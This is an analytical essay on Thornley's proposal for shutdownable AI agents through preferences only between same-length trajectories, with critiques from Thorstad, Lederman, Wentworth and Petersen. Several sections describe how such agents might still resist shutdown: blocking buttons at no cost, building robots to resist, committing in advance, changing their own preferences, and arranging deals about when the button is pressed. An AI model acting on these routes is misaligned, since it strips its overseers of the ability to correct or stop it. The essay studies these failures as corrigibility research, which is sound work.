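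The gaps in a POST-agent's preferences are much wider than those people seem to have. The traveller who couldn't choose between the sea and the mountains, even with a free breakfast by the sea, would presumably choose the sea if somebody also gave her a house there. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, observes that philosophers and economists who defend incomplete preferences generally expect a large enough improvement to produce a preference. No improvement is large enough to give a POST-agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it has no preference between a wasted afternoon and a century of curing diseases.

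Testers could check for POST by offering an agent choices and counting what it picks, without examining its internals. But a network that picks the longer trajectory 999 times in a thousand chooses stochastically, so under a strict reading of the definition it has no preference, even though anyone watching would say it wants to keep running. POST also covers every pair of trajectories, and testers can only estimate the agent's dispositions towards untested pairs from the ones they have tried.

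### From trajectories to lotteries

The apparent danger of POST is that an agent choosing at random between trajectories of different lengths will presumably resist shutdown some of the time when resisting leads to a longer trajectory. Thornley answers that agents capable enough for people to release will never face that choice. They will choose between lotteries in which resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of each length. For example, resisting might make an early shutdown 1% likely and a late one 99% likely, while allowing reverses these figures. He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, however much the probabilities differ.

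He argues that all the agent's options will be same-length lotteries because a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero. An agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way can't raise a probability from zero, whatever it learns. Even if God told it that its life would have a length it had given zero probability, it would still think this impossible, and might accept a bet that lost it everything if God was right and won it nothing otherwise.

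Thornley therefore needs a version of POST for lotteries, which he calls POSL (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries). Developers could train agents to satisfy POSL directly. He also derives it from POST and three more conditions.

For lotteries whose possible trajectories have no length in common, the argument needs only one of these principles, Lederman's Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. POST rules out any such preference because the outcomes differ in length, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

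Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder to handle. For these, Thornley assumes Acyclicity, which means the agent's preferences never run in a circle, and a condition he calls Non-Arbitrariness. Roughly, if the agent has any preferences between such lotteries, it has the most obvious ones, preferring an option whose outcome it likes better in nearly every state of the world and worse in none. Suppose there are three equally likely states and the agent wants to make money for its user.

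| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short life | $3, short life | $3, short life |
| B | $2, short life | $2, short life | $5, long life |
| C | $1, short life | $4, long life | $4, long life |
| D | $3, long life | $3, long life | $3, long life |
| E | $5, short life | $2, long life | $2, long life |
| F | $4, short life | $4, short life | $1, long life |

In two of the three states, the agent makes a dollar more with each option than with the one below it, in a life of the same length. In the remaining state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference. F compares with A in the same way. If two states out of three are enough to count as "nearly every", the agent prefers A to B, B to C and so on down to F, and then F to A. For stricter thresholds, one can build a longer cycle with more states. Acyclicity forbids such cycles, so the agent can't have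 any preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

Non-Arbitrariness seems the easiest of the three conditions for a trained network to break, because the network might learn a few of these preferences without the rest. However, the argument for shutdown doesn't rely on this half of POSL.

### Paying for shifts in probability

The next condition does use preferences between lotteries, and the safety of the design depends on it. Thornley calls it ILPACS, for "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Under this condition, an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries prefers not to sacrifice anything to shift probability between them.

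He illustrates this with an ice cream shop that is giving away an ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. You have no preference between the flavours. For a dollar, the man behind the counter will secretly bias the wheel towards whichever one you name. You would refuse. You would also refuse if you had to pay only when a particular flavour came up, or if, instead of paying, you had to accept a blander version of one flavour.

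More exactly, let X be a lottery that gives X₁ with probability p₁, X₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and let Y give Y₁ with probability q₁, Y₂ with probability q₂ and so on, where every probability is greater than 0 and less than 1. Suppose that the agent

- lacks a preference between any two of X₁, X₂ and the rest,
- weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ, and
- prefers at least one Xᵢ to its Yᵢ.

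Then it prefers X to Y.

Thornley gives two more reasons to expect this of capable agents. Suppose the shop lets you choose your flavour on Mondays but makes you spin the wheel on Tuesdays. If you are happy to spin the wheel on a Monday, it would be strange to pay a bribe on a Tuesday. Training should also discourage such bribes. Trainers have no reason to stop a robot from choosing at random between two identical cups of coffee, but they will train it not to spend its user's money on bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup.

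Applied to trajectory lengths, ILPACS gives Neutrality, under which the agent never accepts a worse outcome just to shift probability between lengths. If X and Y are same-length lotteries, and the agent weakly prefers what X gives to what Y gives for each possible length and strictly prefers it for at least one, then the agent deterministically chooses X.

The proof divides X and Y by length, so that X₁ is X conditional on the shortest possible length, X₂ is X conditional on the next shortest, and so on, and likewise for Y. Because X and Y are same-length lotteries, each of these lengths has positive probability in both. X₁, X₂ and the rest have no lengths in common, so by POSL the agent lacks a preference between them. The other requirements of ILPACS are what Neutrality assumes. The agent therefore prefers X to Y, which on the behavioural definition means that it always chooses X.

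Sami Petersen derives Neutrality another way in unpublished work that Thornley describes. He groups each trajectory with all the trajectories that the agent ranks against it. He assumes that the agent prefers one lottery to another if it is at least as good within every group and better within one. For a POST-agent whose preferences are complete within each length, each group contains all the trajectories of one length, and Neutrality follows.

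### Allowing shutdown when resisting has a cost

Suppose developers have failed to give an agent the goals they intended, and it cares only about making paperclips. It realises that people want to shut it down. In Thornley's example, it can allow the shutdown or spend some of its time resisting. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first timestep but is much more likely to reach a second timestep.

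| | Paperclips if it runs for one timestep | Paperclips if it runs for two | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because it then makes one more paperclip than it would by resisting, whether it runs for one timestep (1 instead of 0) or two (3 instead of 2). Resisting would only make a longer run more likely, and the agent doesn't care about running longer.

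This reasoning doesn't depend on how the paperclips of a short life compare with those of a long one. Suppose we divide the utility of every two-step life by ten. An expected-utility maximiser then values Allow at 0.93 and Resist at 0.18, so it now allows shutdown. The neutral agent's choice stays the same, since 0.3 is still more than 0.2. We could multiply the utilities for each length by a different positive number, and add a different constant for each length, without changing what Neutrality implies.

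Utility indifference needed different corrections for the reward functions R and R′, but a neutral agent leaves the button alone under either one without any correction. Suppose blocking the button reduces the reward by 1. The agent compares interrupted runs only with each other (0 against −1 under R, or 6 against 5 under R′) and finished runs only with each other (10 against 9 under both). Blocking is worse in every comparison, so nobody has to know which function is the agent's, or whether there is a fact about it. This depends on the interrupted runs stopping in the same place. If blocking the button took the agent somewhere else, R and R′ might disagree about which interrupted run was better, and a neutral agent's choice could then depend on which function it had.

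Thornley needs two more conditions to show that the agent never resists shutdown. The first is that, for every available way of resisting, there is an available way of allowing shutdown that has the same possible lengths, and that the agent weakly prefers at each length and strictly prefers at one or more. The second, Maximality, covers choices between more than two options. It says that the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and that it chooses stochastically among the rest. The first condition and Neutrality imply that, for each way of resisting, there is an available way of allowing shutdown that the agent prefers. By Maximality, it therefore never resists.

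None of these steps needs a utility function over all trajectories.

| Step | What the agent's preferences must be like |
|---|---|
| POST | It ranks many pairs of trajectories of the same length and no pairs of different lengths |
| POST to POSL | Its preferences between lotteries meet the three extra conditions |
| POSL to Neutrality | It avoids paying for shifts between lotteries that it doesn't rank |
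| Neutrality to allowing shutdown | At each length, it ranks some way of allowing shutdown at least as high as resisting, and higher at one length |

The agent's rankings of trajectories of the same length don't have to be complete, as long as they cover the options in question. Thornley thinks resisting almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. This should hold for nearly any goal. If there were no fact about whether an agent wanted paperclips or staples, it could still leave the button alone and use the spare time to make a few of each, which would be better than resisting on either interpretation.

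Thorstad compares a neutral agent, which decides length by length, to a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man has forgotten that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, due to James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You would rather not have paid whether or not your windshield survives, but you should probably pay. Thornley replies that you prefer a whole windshield without the $10 to a smashed one with it, whereas a POST-agent has no preference for a long life with 2 paperclips over a short life with 1. This seems right as a defence of the agent's consistency.

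Thorstad also has a practical complaint, which the reply doesn't address. Longer lives are often better for everyone, because an agent can use the time to do more good. In his example, an agent collects coins in a small grid for two timesteps, unless it presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins the extra time would bring. He calls this a high "safety tax", and doubts that it is justified without better evidence that ordinary agents would resist shutdown.

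### When resisting is free or worthwhile

Neutrality does not rule out resisting shutdown when the agent gives up nothing by doing so. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, on top of the only button that shuts it down. Any plan that left the button usable would make fewer paperclips. He points out that the agent isn't trying to resist and would have left the button alone if it had been somewhere else, so people could simply install several ways to shut it down. But a neutral agent won't move its factory even a metre to keep a button clear if that means making one fewer paperclip. People would have to install enough buttons that at least one stayed usable whatever the agent might build.

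The agent may also build other agents to help it. Thornley thinks the easiest way would be to copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to run a training process, and would then have its own trouble getting the helper to do what it wants. People would also find it easier to watch for this than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

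An agent might also value resistance for its own sake. If blocking the button were worth two extra paperclips to the agent in the first example, Resist would be worth 2 in a short life and 4 in a long one, against 1 and 3 for Allow. Neutrality would then ensure that the agent resists. According to Thornley, this is in practice the only kind of preference between trajectories of the same length that his proposal has to exclude. Indeterminate goals could also cause a problem here. If one admissible utility function assigns value to blocking the button and another doesn't, the guarantee that the agent won't resist holds only on the second. Even a weak aversion to resisting would help, since it would further lower the value of Resist to the agent.

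A less obvious exception arises when an agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose it thinks that if it resists and is still running at the second timestep, it must be very powerful, and so could make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is still worse if it runs for one timestep (0 paperclips against 1) but is now better if it runs for two (10 against 3). Neutrality doesn't apply, so the agent may resist. Thornley replies that an agent that allows shutdown and is still running has also learned something good, that people will let it pursue its goals. He also expects such evidence to matter less as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities and of how people behave.

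His most interesting reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt is better evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. In his revised example, an all-out attempt gives the agent a 90% chance of reaching a second timestep, and 10 paperclips if it does. A token attempt gives it a 10.01% chance and 11 paperclips. Neutrality makes the agent prefer the token attempt, which is hardly more likely to work than doing nothing. But this reply relies on low-effort attempts being ineffective. A neutral agent ignores how likely each length is, so it has no objection to a low-effort method that works. A very capable agent might have several such methods.

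### Incomplete preferences and indeterminate ones

An agent with a preferential gap between a long life and a short one definitely doesn't rank the two. If a network has no determinate goal, there may be no fact about whether it prefers the long life, prefers the short one, is indifferent or has a gap. The network then lacks a preference in a sense, but that doesn't by itself bring it close to POST.

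Philosophers draw a similar distinction when discussing hard choices, such as a choice between two very different careers that a slightly higher salary for either wouldn't settle. John Broome thinks it is usually vague which career is better in such cases, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Ruth Chang thinks there is a definite answer, which is that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Broome and Chang are writing about what is better, whereas Thornley is writing about what an agent chooses. His definition can cover an agent that treats short and long lives as on a par, provided that the agent picks between them at random and keeps doing so after any improvement.

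Vagueness about what an agent wants differs from a preferential gap, because the agent can still choose consistently. For example, a network might always choose the longer of two trajectories, even though its history and inner workings leave open whether it values running for longer, values something that usually comes with it, or values nothing at all. That network definitely fails POST, because it doesn't choose stochastically between trajectories of different lengths. So indeterminate goals don't make an agent safe in the way that preferential gaps do. They don't prevent it from satisfying POST either, because how often it picks each option can be determinate even if its goals are not.

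Some interpretation is still needed, because whether Allow beats Resist at each length depends on what the agent expects to happen at that length, as the example about evidence of power shows. A critic who doubts that networks have determinate goals may well doubt that they have determinate beliefs. This probably doesn't matter much in a simple test where the agent has learned what each option leads to, but in a novel situation people could disagree about which lotteries the agent was choosing between, and so about whether it had been neutral.

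### Representing POST with many utility functions

Economists' standard model of incomplete preferences also seems to suit indeterminate goals. In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, in a passage that Lederman quotes. Later work, including a 2004 paper by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, kept the other axioms and replaced the single utility function with a set of them. Roughly, the agent prefers X to Y only if X has the higher expected utility on every function in the set. If the set contains all of the agent's admissible utility functions, the agent acts only on preferences that all of them support.

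It is easy to find a set that gives POST. Let u(t) be the utility of a trajectory t, such as the number of paperclips in it, and let c(length) be an amount that depends only on the trajectory's length. The set contains

u(t) + c(length)

for every possible choice of c. Two trajectories of the same length receive the same amount, so all the functions agree about which is better. If the lengths differ, some functions favour the longer trajectory and others the shorter, so the agent doesn't rank them.

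Now apply this to Allow and Resist. Let c be 0 for a life of one timestep, and write c for the amount added to a life of two. The expected utilities are

Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (3 + c) = 1.2 + 0.1c

Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (2 + c) = 1.8 + 0.9c.

If c = 0, Resist scores 1.8 and Allow scores 1.2. If c = −10, Resist scores −7.2 and Allow scores 0.2. The scores are equal at c = −0.75. Since the functions rank the options differently, the agent has no preference between allowing shutdown and resisting it. On the behavioural definition, it will choose stochastically, and so will sometimes resist.

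This agent satisfies both POST and POSL. It ranks two lotteries only if they give each length the same probability, because otherwise some choice of c would outweigh everything else. But it violates ILPACS. In the ice cream shop, the agent might consider the bribe, since on one of its functions pistachio is worth far more than vanilla. Thornley thinks you would refuse whether or not your preferences between flavours were complete. But flavours of ice cream matter so little that most customers are probably close to indifferent, so his example is weak evidence about the harder case. Someone torn between law and music might reasonably be unsure whether to pay a small fee for a better chance of a place at law school. Developers would therefore have to check that an agent satisfies ILPACS, and can't assume it does merely because its preferences are incomplete.

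The set of functions also gives the wrong answer for a reason that choosing better functions wouldn't fix. Lederman notes that all representations of this kind imply Independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Thornley uses three lotteries, given here in paperclips, to show that Neutrality conflicts with this axiom.

| | One timestep | Two timesteps |
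|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (probability 0.8) | 6 (probability 0.2) |
| Y | 1 (probability 0.2) | 5 (probability 0.8) |
| Z | – | 1 (for certain) |

A neutral agent prefers X to Y because Y does equally well in a short life and worse in a long one. Now suppose a coin toss gives the agent its choice of X or Y on heads, and Z on tails. If the agent chose X, a long life most likely came from Z, and the average number of paperclips in a long life is about 1.8. If it chose Y, a long life is more likely to have come from Y itself, and the average is about 2.8. A short life is worth 1 either way. The agent therefore prefers the gamble with Y to the gamble with X, although it prefers X on its own to Y on its own.

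Lederman offers an argument for giving up Independence. He describes a consumer who wouldn't prefer to gain four apples and lose two oranges, or to gain four oranges and lose two apples, but would like one more of each. A coin toss between the two trades gives her one more of each on average. If she values the toss by that average, she prefers it to what she has, although she prefers neither of its possible results. Lederman thinks she shouldn't prefer the toss, so he keeps Negative Dominance and rejects Independence. He also proves that a reasonably strong theory of this kind is consistent. But the set of functions for POST satisfies both Negative Dominance and Independence, so his argument gives no direct reason to prefer Neutrality to that set.

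The reversal also matters in practice for an agent near an off switch. Suppose that after good news the agent gets X by allowing shutdown and Y by resisting, and that after bad news it gets Z. A neutral agent allows shutdown once it has heard good news, but before it hears, it would rather commit itself to resisting. Thornley admits that this is a flaw and describes an agent that builds a robot in advance to resist for it. He expects the flaw to cause little trouble, since the agent must be able to bind itself and doing so uses resources. In his example, the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs a dollar. If building the robot in plain view saves money, the agent will do that, even though people are then almost certain to notice and shut it down.

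## Where a utility function returns: usefulness and repeated choice

A neutral agent can leave its off switch alone without having a utility function over all its possible lives, but people also need it to do some work. Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good as the other however long the agent runs, and that is rarely true of a choice between a benefit now and a benefit later. In Thornley's example, an agent that earns money for its user can take a dollar at once or make an investment that pays three dollars at the next timestep if the agent is still running.

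| | Dollars if it runs for one timestep (probability 0.01) | Dollars if it runs for two (probability 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 |

Invest earns $2.97 on average and Exploit earns $1, so the user would want the agent to invest. But Exploit is better in a short life and Invest is better in a long one, so Neutrality doesn't apply. An agent with no other preferences between lotteries would choose at random every time it faced such an investment, which would make it safe but close to useless.

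Thornley therefore reintroduces utility functions by extending the condition to Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

### One utility function for each length

POST requires gaps only between lives of different lengths, so it allows the agent's preferences to satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately among lives of each length. If they do, the axioms give one utility function for lives of one timestep, u₁, another for lives of two timesteps, u₂, and so on, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit. The zeros don't affect the comparison between two options with the same possible lengths, because adding a constant to u₂ raises both of their totals equally. The units do matter, because adding utility in a short life to utility in a long one requires a rate of exchange.

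Thornley sets this rate with a device he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Take two lotteries that each give an even chance of a short life and a long one. Early pays a dollar if the life is short and nothing if it is long. Late pays a dollar if the life is long and nothing if it is short. If the agent is indifferent between them, an extra dollar makes the same difference to u₁ as to u₂. In general, for lotteries X and Y over lives of length l and lotteries X′ and Y′ over lives of length m,

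u_l(X) − u_l(Y) = u_m(X′) − u_m(Y′)

exactly when the agent is indifferent between an even chance of X or Y′ and an even chance of Y or X′.

Trainers can choose the exchange rate between payoffs at different lengths. To make a dollar count equally at both lengths, they train the agent to choose randomly between Early and Late. They then train it to pick Early reliably when Early pays two dollars instead of one, and to respond the same way to other improvements. Without this further training, the random choice might reflect a preferential gap instead of indifference. Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, one pair of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent fixes the rate between two lengths, and any other such pair would give the same rate.

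We can now state Neutrality+ exactly. Write Xᵢ for what X gives if the life has length i. If X and Y have the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

The calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the two lengths. If a dollar counts equally in a short life and a long one, Exploit totals 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. If a dollar in a long life counts only a quarter as much, Exploit totals 1.25 and Invest totals 0.75, so the agent chooses Exploit. It invests whenever a dollar in a long life counts more than half as much as one in a short life.

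The derivation replaces this comparison with a chain of easier ones. In the table, A and B are lotteries that give each length with probability one half, and a dollar counts equally at both lengths.

| Option | Short life | Long life | Compared with the option above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0 | 3 | – |
| A | 0 | 2.5 | Worse, by Neutrality |
| B | 1.25 | 1.25 | Exactly as good, by the Ramsey Yardstick |
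| Exploit | 1 | 1 | Worse, by Neutrality |

If the agent's preferences are transitive, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

With more than two lengths, Thornley shifts utility between one pair of lengths at a time, and this requires a further condition. If two lotteries agree on the probability of each length, the agent must be indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between mixing each of them with the same third lottery. He expects capable agents to satisfy this condition by default, but as he states it, it conflicts with Neutrality+. Suppose we mix Early with a short life that earns nothing, giving each probability one half, and do the same with Late. In the mixture with Early, short lives earn a third of a dollar on average and long ones earn nothing, so the total is 1/3. In the mixture with Late, long lives earn a dollar and short ones earn nothing, so the total is 1. The agent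 therefore prefers the mixture with Late, although the condition requires it to be indifferent. This looks like a repairable slip, because the proofs need only third lotteries that share no lengths with the other two, or that give the lengths in the same proportions, and those cause no conflict.

### What the scales do

The scales work like beliefs about how long the agent will run. With equal scales, the agent acts as if a short life and a long one were equally likely. If the long life's scale is cut to a quarter, it acts as if a short life were four times as likely as a long one. Thornley points out that trainers can use the scales to make an agent act on any probability distribution over lifespans while its real beliefs stay accurate. He compares the agent to a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment. If the chance of dying soon were small, she would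 save for the future, but she wouldn't bother to protect herself against death.

However, the agent's weights don't change when the real odds do. Suppose its users announce that they will almost certainly retire it after the first timestep, so the chance of a long life falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The totals are still 2 and 3, so the agent still invests. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for making long-term investments when people are very likely to shut them down first, but his own agent does the same unless somebody retrains its scales.

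The shutdown result does not depend on the choice of scales. If one option is at least as good at every length and better at one, every set of positive weights gives it the higher total, so Neutrality+ implies Neutrality on every choice of scales. Let w be the weight of utility in a long life relative to a short one. In the earlier paperclip example, allowing shutdown totals 1 + 3w and resisting totals 2w, so the agent allows shutdown for every positive w.

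If no fact settles whether an agent's weight w is 1/4 or 1, then no fact settles whether exploiting or investing serves its goals better, and its users may get poor investments. Under either weight, however, the agent allows shutdown in the paperclip example.

This protection covers only the cases where Neutrality applies. The earlier agent, which would take surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence of its own power, expects 10 paperclips in a long life if it resists and 3 if it doesn't. Neutrality leaves its choice open, but under Neutrality+ allowing shutdown totals 1 + 3w and resisting totals 10w, so the agent resists whenever w is more than 1/7. To invest in the example above, it needs a w of more than 1/2, so no value of w makes it both invest in that case and allow shutdown in this one. The patience that makes an agent useful also favours resistance in these exceptional cases,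 so much depends on Thornley's argument that such cases will be rare and that the agent will prefer feeble attempts to serious ones.

No choice of scales can fix what Thornley calls recklessness, either. In his example, an agent can earn $1 by working, which leaves it a 99% chance of carrying on and earning another $100, or steal $2, which cuts that chance to 1%. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns more in both a short life ($2 against $1) and a long one ($102 against $101), so a neutral agent always steals. Thornley replies that the agent won't resist shutdown, so people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike breaking the law.

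An agent that cares only about money can't easily be made safe without also being reckless. Suppose it could earn $2 and probably be shut down, or spend $1 of that on disabling its button and probably carry on. The figures are the same as in the theft case, so if the agent would give up a dollar to keep running there, it would do so here as well. Trainers therefore have to teach it to object to theft itself, and to each other thing that people would shut it down for. Retraining can correct the agent after a two-dollar theft, but it couldn't reverse the damage from some reckless acts.

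### Does this concede the point?

Thornley says that an agent with Neutrality+ has complete preferences over lotteries with the same possible lengths. He has argued that competent agents will face no other lotteries once people release them, so their preferences over the options they actually face will be complete. He gives this as one reason for dropping his original name for the idea, the "Incomplete Preferences Proposal". He says the gaps in the agent's preferences play a "vital but indirect role". Trainers instil these gaps by giving the agent choices between lives of different lengths, and the gaps later lead the agent to ignore how likely each length is.

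This means the proposal presupposes a utility function in the descriptive sense. Each of u₁, u₂ and the rest is a utility function that fits the agent's choices among lives of one length, and the scales combine them into a number for every option. But nobody has to write a function into the system, and the argument does not require an inner state that represents one.

That number still isn't an expected utility. Because the agent violates Independence, as described in the previous section, we can't assign a value to each possible life and predict the agent's choices by averaging those values, weighted by their probabilities. A useful neutral agent has a family of utility functions and rates of exchange between them, but no single utility function over all its lives.

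A critic can fairly say that usefulness, on this account, requires a lot of a trained network. Its choices must come close to satisfying four axioms at every length, and the scales must be determinate enough to guide it between lengths. The guarantee about shutdown requires much less, since the agent needs only to rank the options in front of it at each length. If a network's choices were too erratic to fit any utility function, it would be a poor investor, but people could still switch it off as long as it reliably avoided giving anything up to change how long it ran.

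### Swapping in circles

The gaps in an agent's preferences still matter after training, even if the released agent never faces a choice that reveals one. If the agent came to prefer longer lives, it could have a reason to give something up for a better chance of one. Arguments about money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards, suggest that it might have a motive to close the gaps.

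The traveller had no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, whether or not the week by the sea included a free breakfast. Suppose she has booked the sea with breakfast. If somebody offers to swap it for the mountains, she may accept. If somebody then offers to swap the mountains for the sea without breakfast, she may accept again, and she will have given up the breakfast for nothing.

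She could accept a swap only when she strictly preferred what she was getting. This prevents that loss but exposes her to another. Suppose she holds the booking without breakfast, and can swap it for the mountains and then swap the mountains for the sea with breakfast. She refuses the first swap, so she never gets the breakfast. Her strategy is dominated, meaning another available plan was certain to give her something she preferred.

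*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, generalizes from such cases. Wentworth had earlier described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom. He thought this harmless, though no utility function over toppings could describe it. He and Lorell now hold that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, and they expect agents with such preferences to make contracts or commitments that complete them.

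An agent with gaps in its preferences can be pictured as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023), Wentworth applies this picture to a shutdown button and worries that the members will make deals. Suppose that one member counts only what the agent earns in long lives and the other counts only what it earns in short ones. The agent is equally likely to receive either of two kinds of news. After the first kind, a long life earns $10 and a short life earns $2. After the second, the amounts are reversed. If a coin toss decides the length of the agent's life regardless of the news, each member expects $3. If they agree that the agent will have a long life after the first kind of news and a short life after the second, each expects $5. An agent that keeps to this deal prevents the button from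 being pressed after the first kind of news and causes it to be pressed after the second.

A neutral agent would also have reason to take this deal, because it raises average earnings from $6 to $10 in both long and short lives. Taking it would again be managing the news, and Thornley replies that such commitments usually cost something.

He also denies that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated strategies. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he argues that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". Under this rule, the agent turns down a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option below the current one, without considering where the trade might lead. An agent that looked further ahead could accept the mountains on the way to the breakfast.

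### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, avoids both losses. At each choice, the agent finds the plans that are currently acceptable and rules out any that another acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier point. It may pick any plan that is left. The traveller who starts with breakfast can keep it or go to the mountains, but she can't end up by the sea without breakfast. If she takes the mountains and is then offered the sea without breakfast, she declines because she could have kept the better booking she started with. If she starts without breakfast, she makes the first exchange, and then either stays with the mountains or goes on to get her breakfast.

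The theorems assume a mild kind of consistency. If an agent's weak preferences form a cycle, none of the preferences in it can be strict. Under this assumption, what Petersen can prove depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

- A myopic agent considers only the next step. If it knows what its choices lead to, its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, though it may still wander into one.
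- A naive agent plans ahead but reconsiders at every step. With Petersen's rule, it never ends up with something worse than another plan would have given it. This also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated agent works backwards from its last choice, predicting what it will do at each point. It avoids dominated plans too, without that restriction on probabilities.
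- A resolute agent chooses a plan at the outset and carries it out even if it would later prefer to do something else. It avoids dominated plans almost by definition, and Petersen doesn't set out a proof.

If these theorems are right, an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximising a utility function. Petersen's rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, but not to choose against its preferences.

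### The trouble with sticking to a plan

Thornley relies on resolute choice to answer the money pumps. He reports an objection from Johan Gustafsson, who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments* and holds that resolute choice is irrational. The objection is that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on the past, but the traveller refuses the plain booking only because of a breakfast that is no longer on offer. Thornley replies that engineers need to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it obviously can. This seems a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it leaves open whether training would produce agents that behave this way.

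A bigger difficulty is that resolute choice can make a neutral agent resist shutdown. In the coin-toss example from the previous section, if the coin lands heads, the agent gets X by allowing shutdown and Y by resisting. Before the toss it prefers the plan to resist, but after heads it prefers to allow shutdown.

This reversal allows a different money pump. Suppose the paperclips in that example are dollars, and a neutral agent with equal scales will get X if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, a trader charges it ten cents to switch to Y. If the coin lands heads, he charges another ten cents to switch back to X. The agent accepts both trades, and however the coin lands, it ends up poorer than if it had refused to trade.

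A resolute agent escapes the second charge by keeping to its plan, and its plan was to resist. Thornley's reassurance about managing the news depends partly on the agent having to give something up to bind itself, but an agent that can stick to a plan it no longer prefers can bind itself without giving anything up. The ability that protects the gaps in its preferences from one kind of money pump therefore weakens the argument that it will leave the button alone.

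Sophisticated choice looks better here. An agent that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first, keep its money, and allow shutdown after heads. It would still want to commit itself to resisting shutdown if it found a cheap enough way. Petersen's results about uncertainty don't remove this incentive, because they don't cover a neutral agent. They represent the agent's preferences by a set of ordinary desirability functions, which never produce such reversals.

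An agent might also change its preferences to protect itself. Thornley acknowledges that if it came to prefer Y to X, it would resist shutdown when resisting gave Y. He expects such changes to be difficult and to take many resources. He thinks a neutral agent would make them in the way that used the fewest resources, and that people would probably notice the changes. He adds that the most tempting change would be to shut itself down immediately after any news except the very best. That would be fairly harmless, but the agent would do very little work.

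### Trammelling

An agent that follows Petersen's rule may avoid losses only by gradually closing the gaps in its preferences, a process he calls trammelling. As the agent makes more choices, fewer options remain acceptable to it, until it behaves like an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen denies that this happens for an agent that has beliefs about all the choices it may face. He describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict what it will eat, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it could just as well have gone for the water. Likewise, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans, and carrying it out doesn't change which plans were acceptable at the start. If somebody offered it the same options again with one improved, its choice could still go either way, like the traveller's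 when the hotel by the sea added a free breakfast.

Wentworth answers that which plans were acceptable at the start matters little to the people who control the button. If the agent picks a plan on which nobody presses it, the agent may from then on act to prevent a press. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe. Those plans show that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability between trajectories of different lengths, and safety also depends on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal. He says he hasn't yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed his rule and met all those conditions. The theorems therefore show that preference gaps needn't leave an agent worse off, but not that an agent with such gaps will leave its button alone.

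Another commenter on Petersen's article describes an agent that lets people switch it off after arranging to come back on later in better circumstances. If the agent has no preference between being on and being off, but prefers being on in better circumstances to being on now, it will always move towards the off switch first rather than stay on. Petersen replies that it may still end up either off or back on, and has no reason to favour one over the other. This is true of where it ends up, but the agent has still influenced the button to get there.

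Trammelling can occur when an agent meets choices that it never considered possible. Suppose an agent turns down a short life earning $5 for a long one earning $3, and is then unexpectedly offered a short life earning $4. It has no preference between this new option and the long life. But it must refuse the new option to avoid ending up with something worse than the $5 short life it knew it could have had. After passing up a good early shutdown, the agent therefore reliably passes up worse ones.

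Petersen proves that such effects have a limit. If no new outcomes appear, the agent's choices stay as open as they were. If new ones appear, its choice always remains arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are classes of comparable outcomes. For a POST-agent that ranks all lives of the same length, each length is one class, so the best life of each length always remains acceptable. The proof assumes that the unforeseen choices involve no chance events, but an agent that doesn't know when people will press its button faces many such events. Petersen leaves choices that involve chance for later work.

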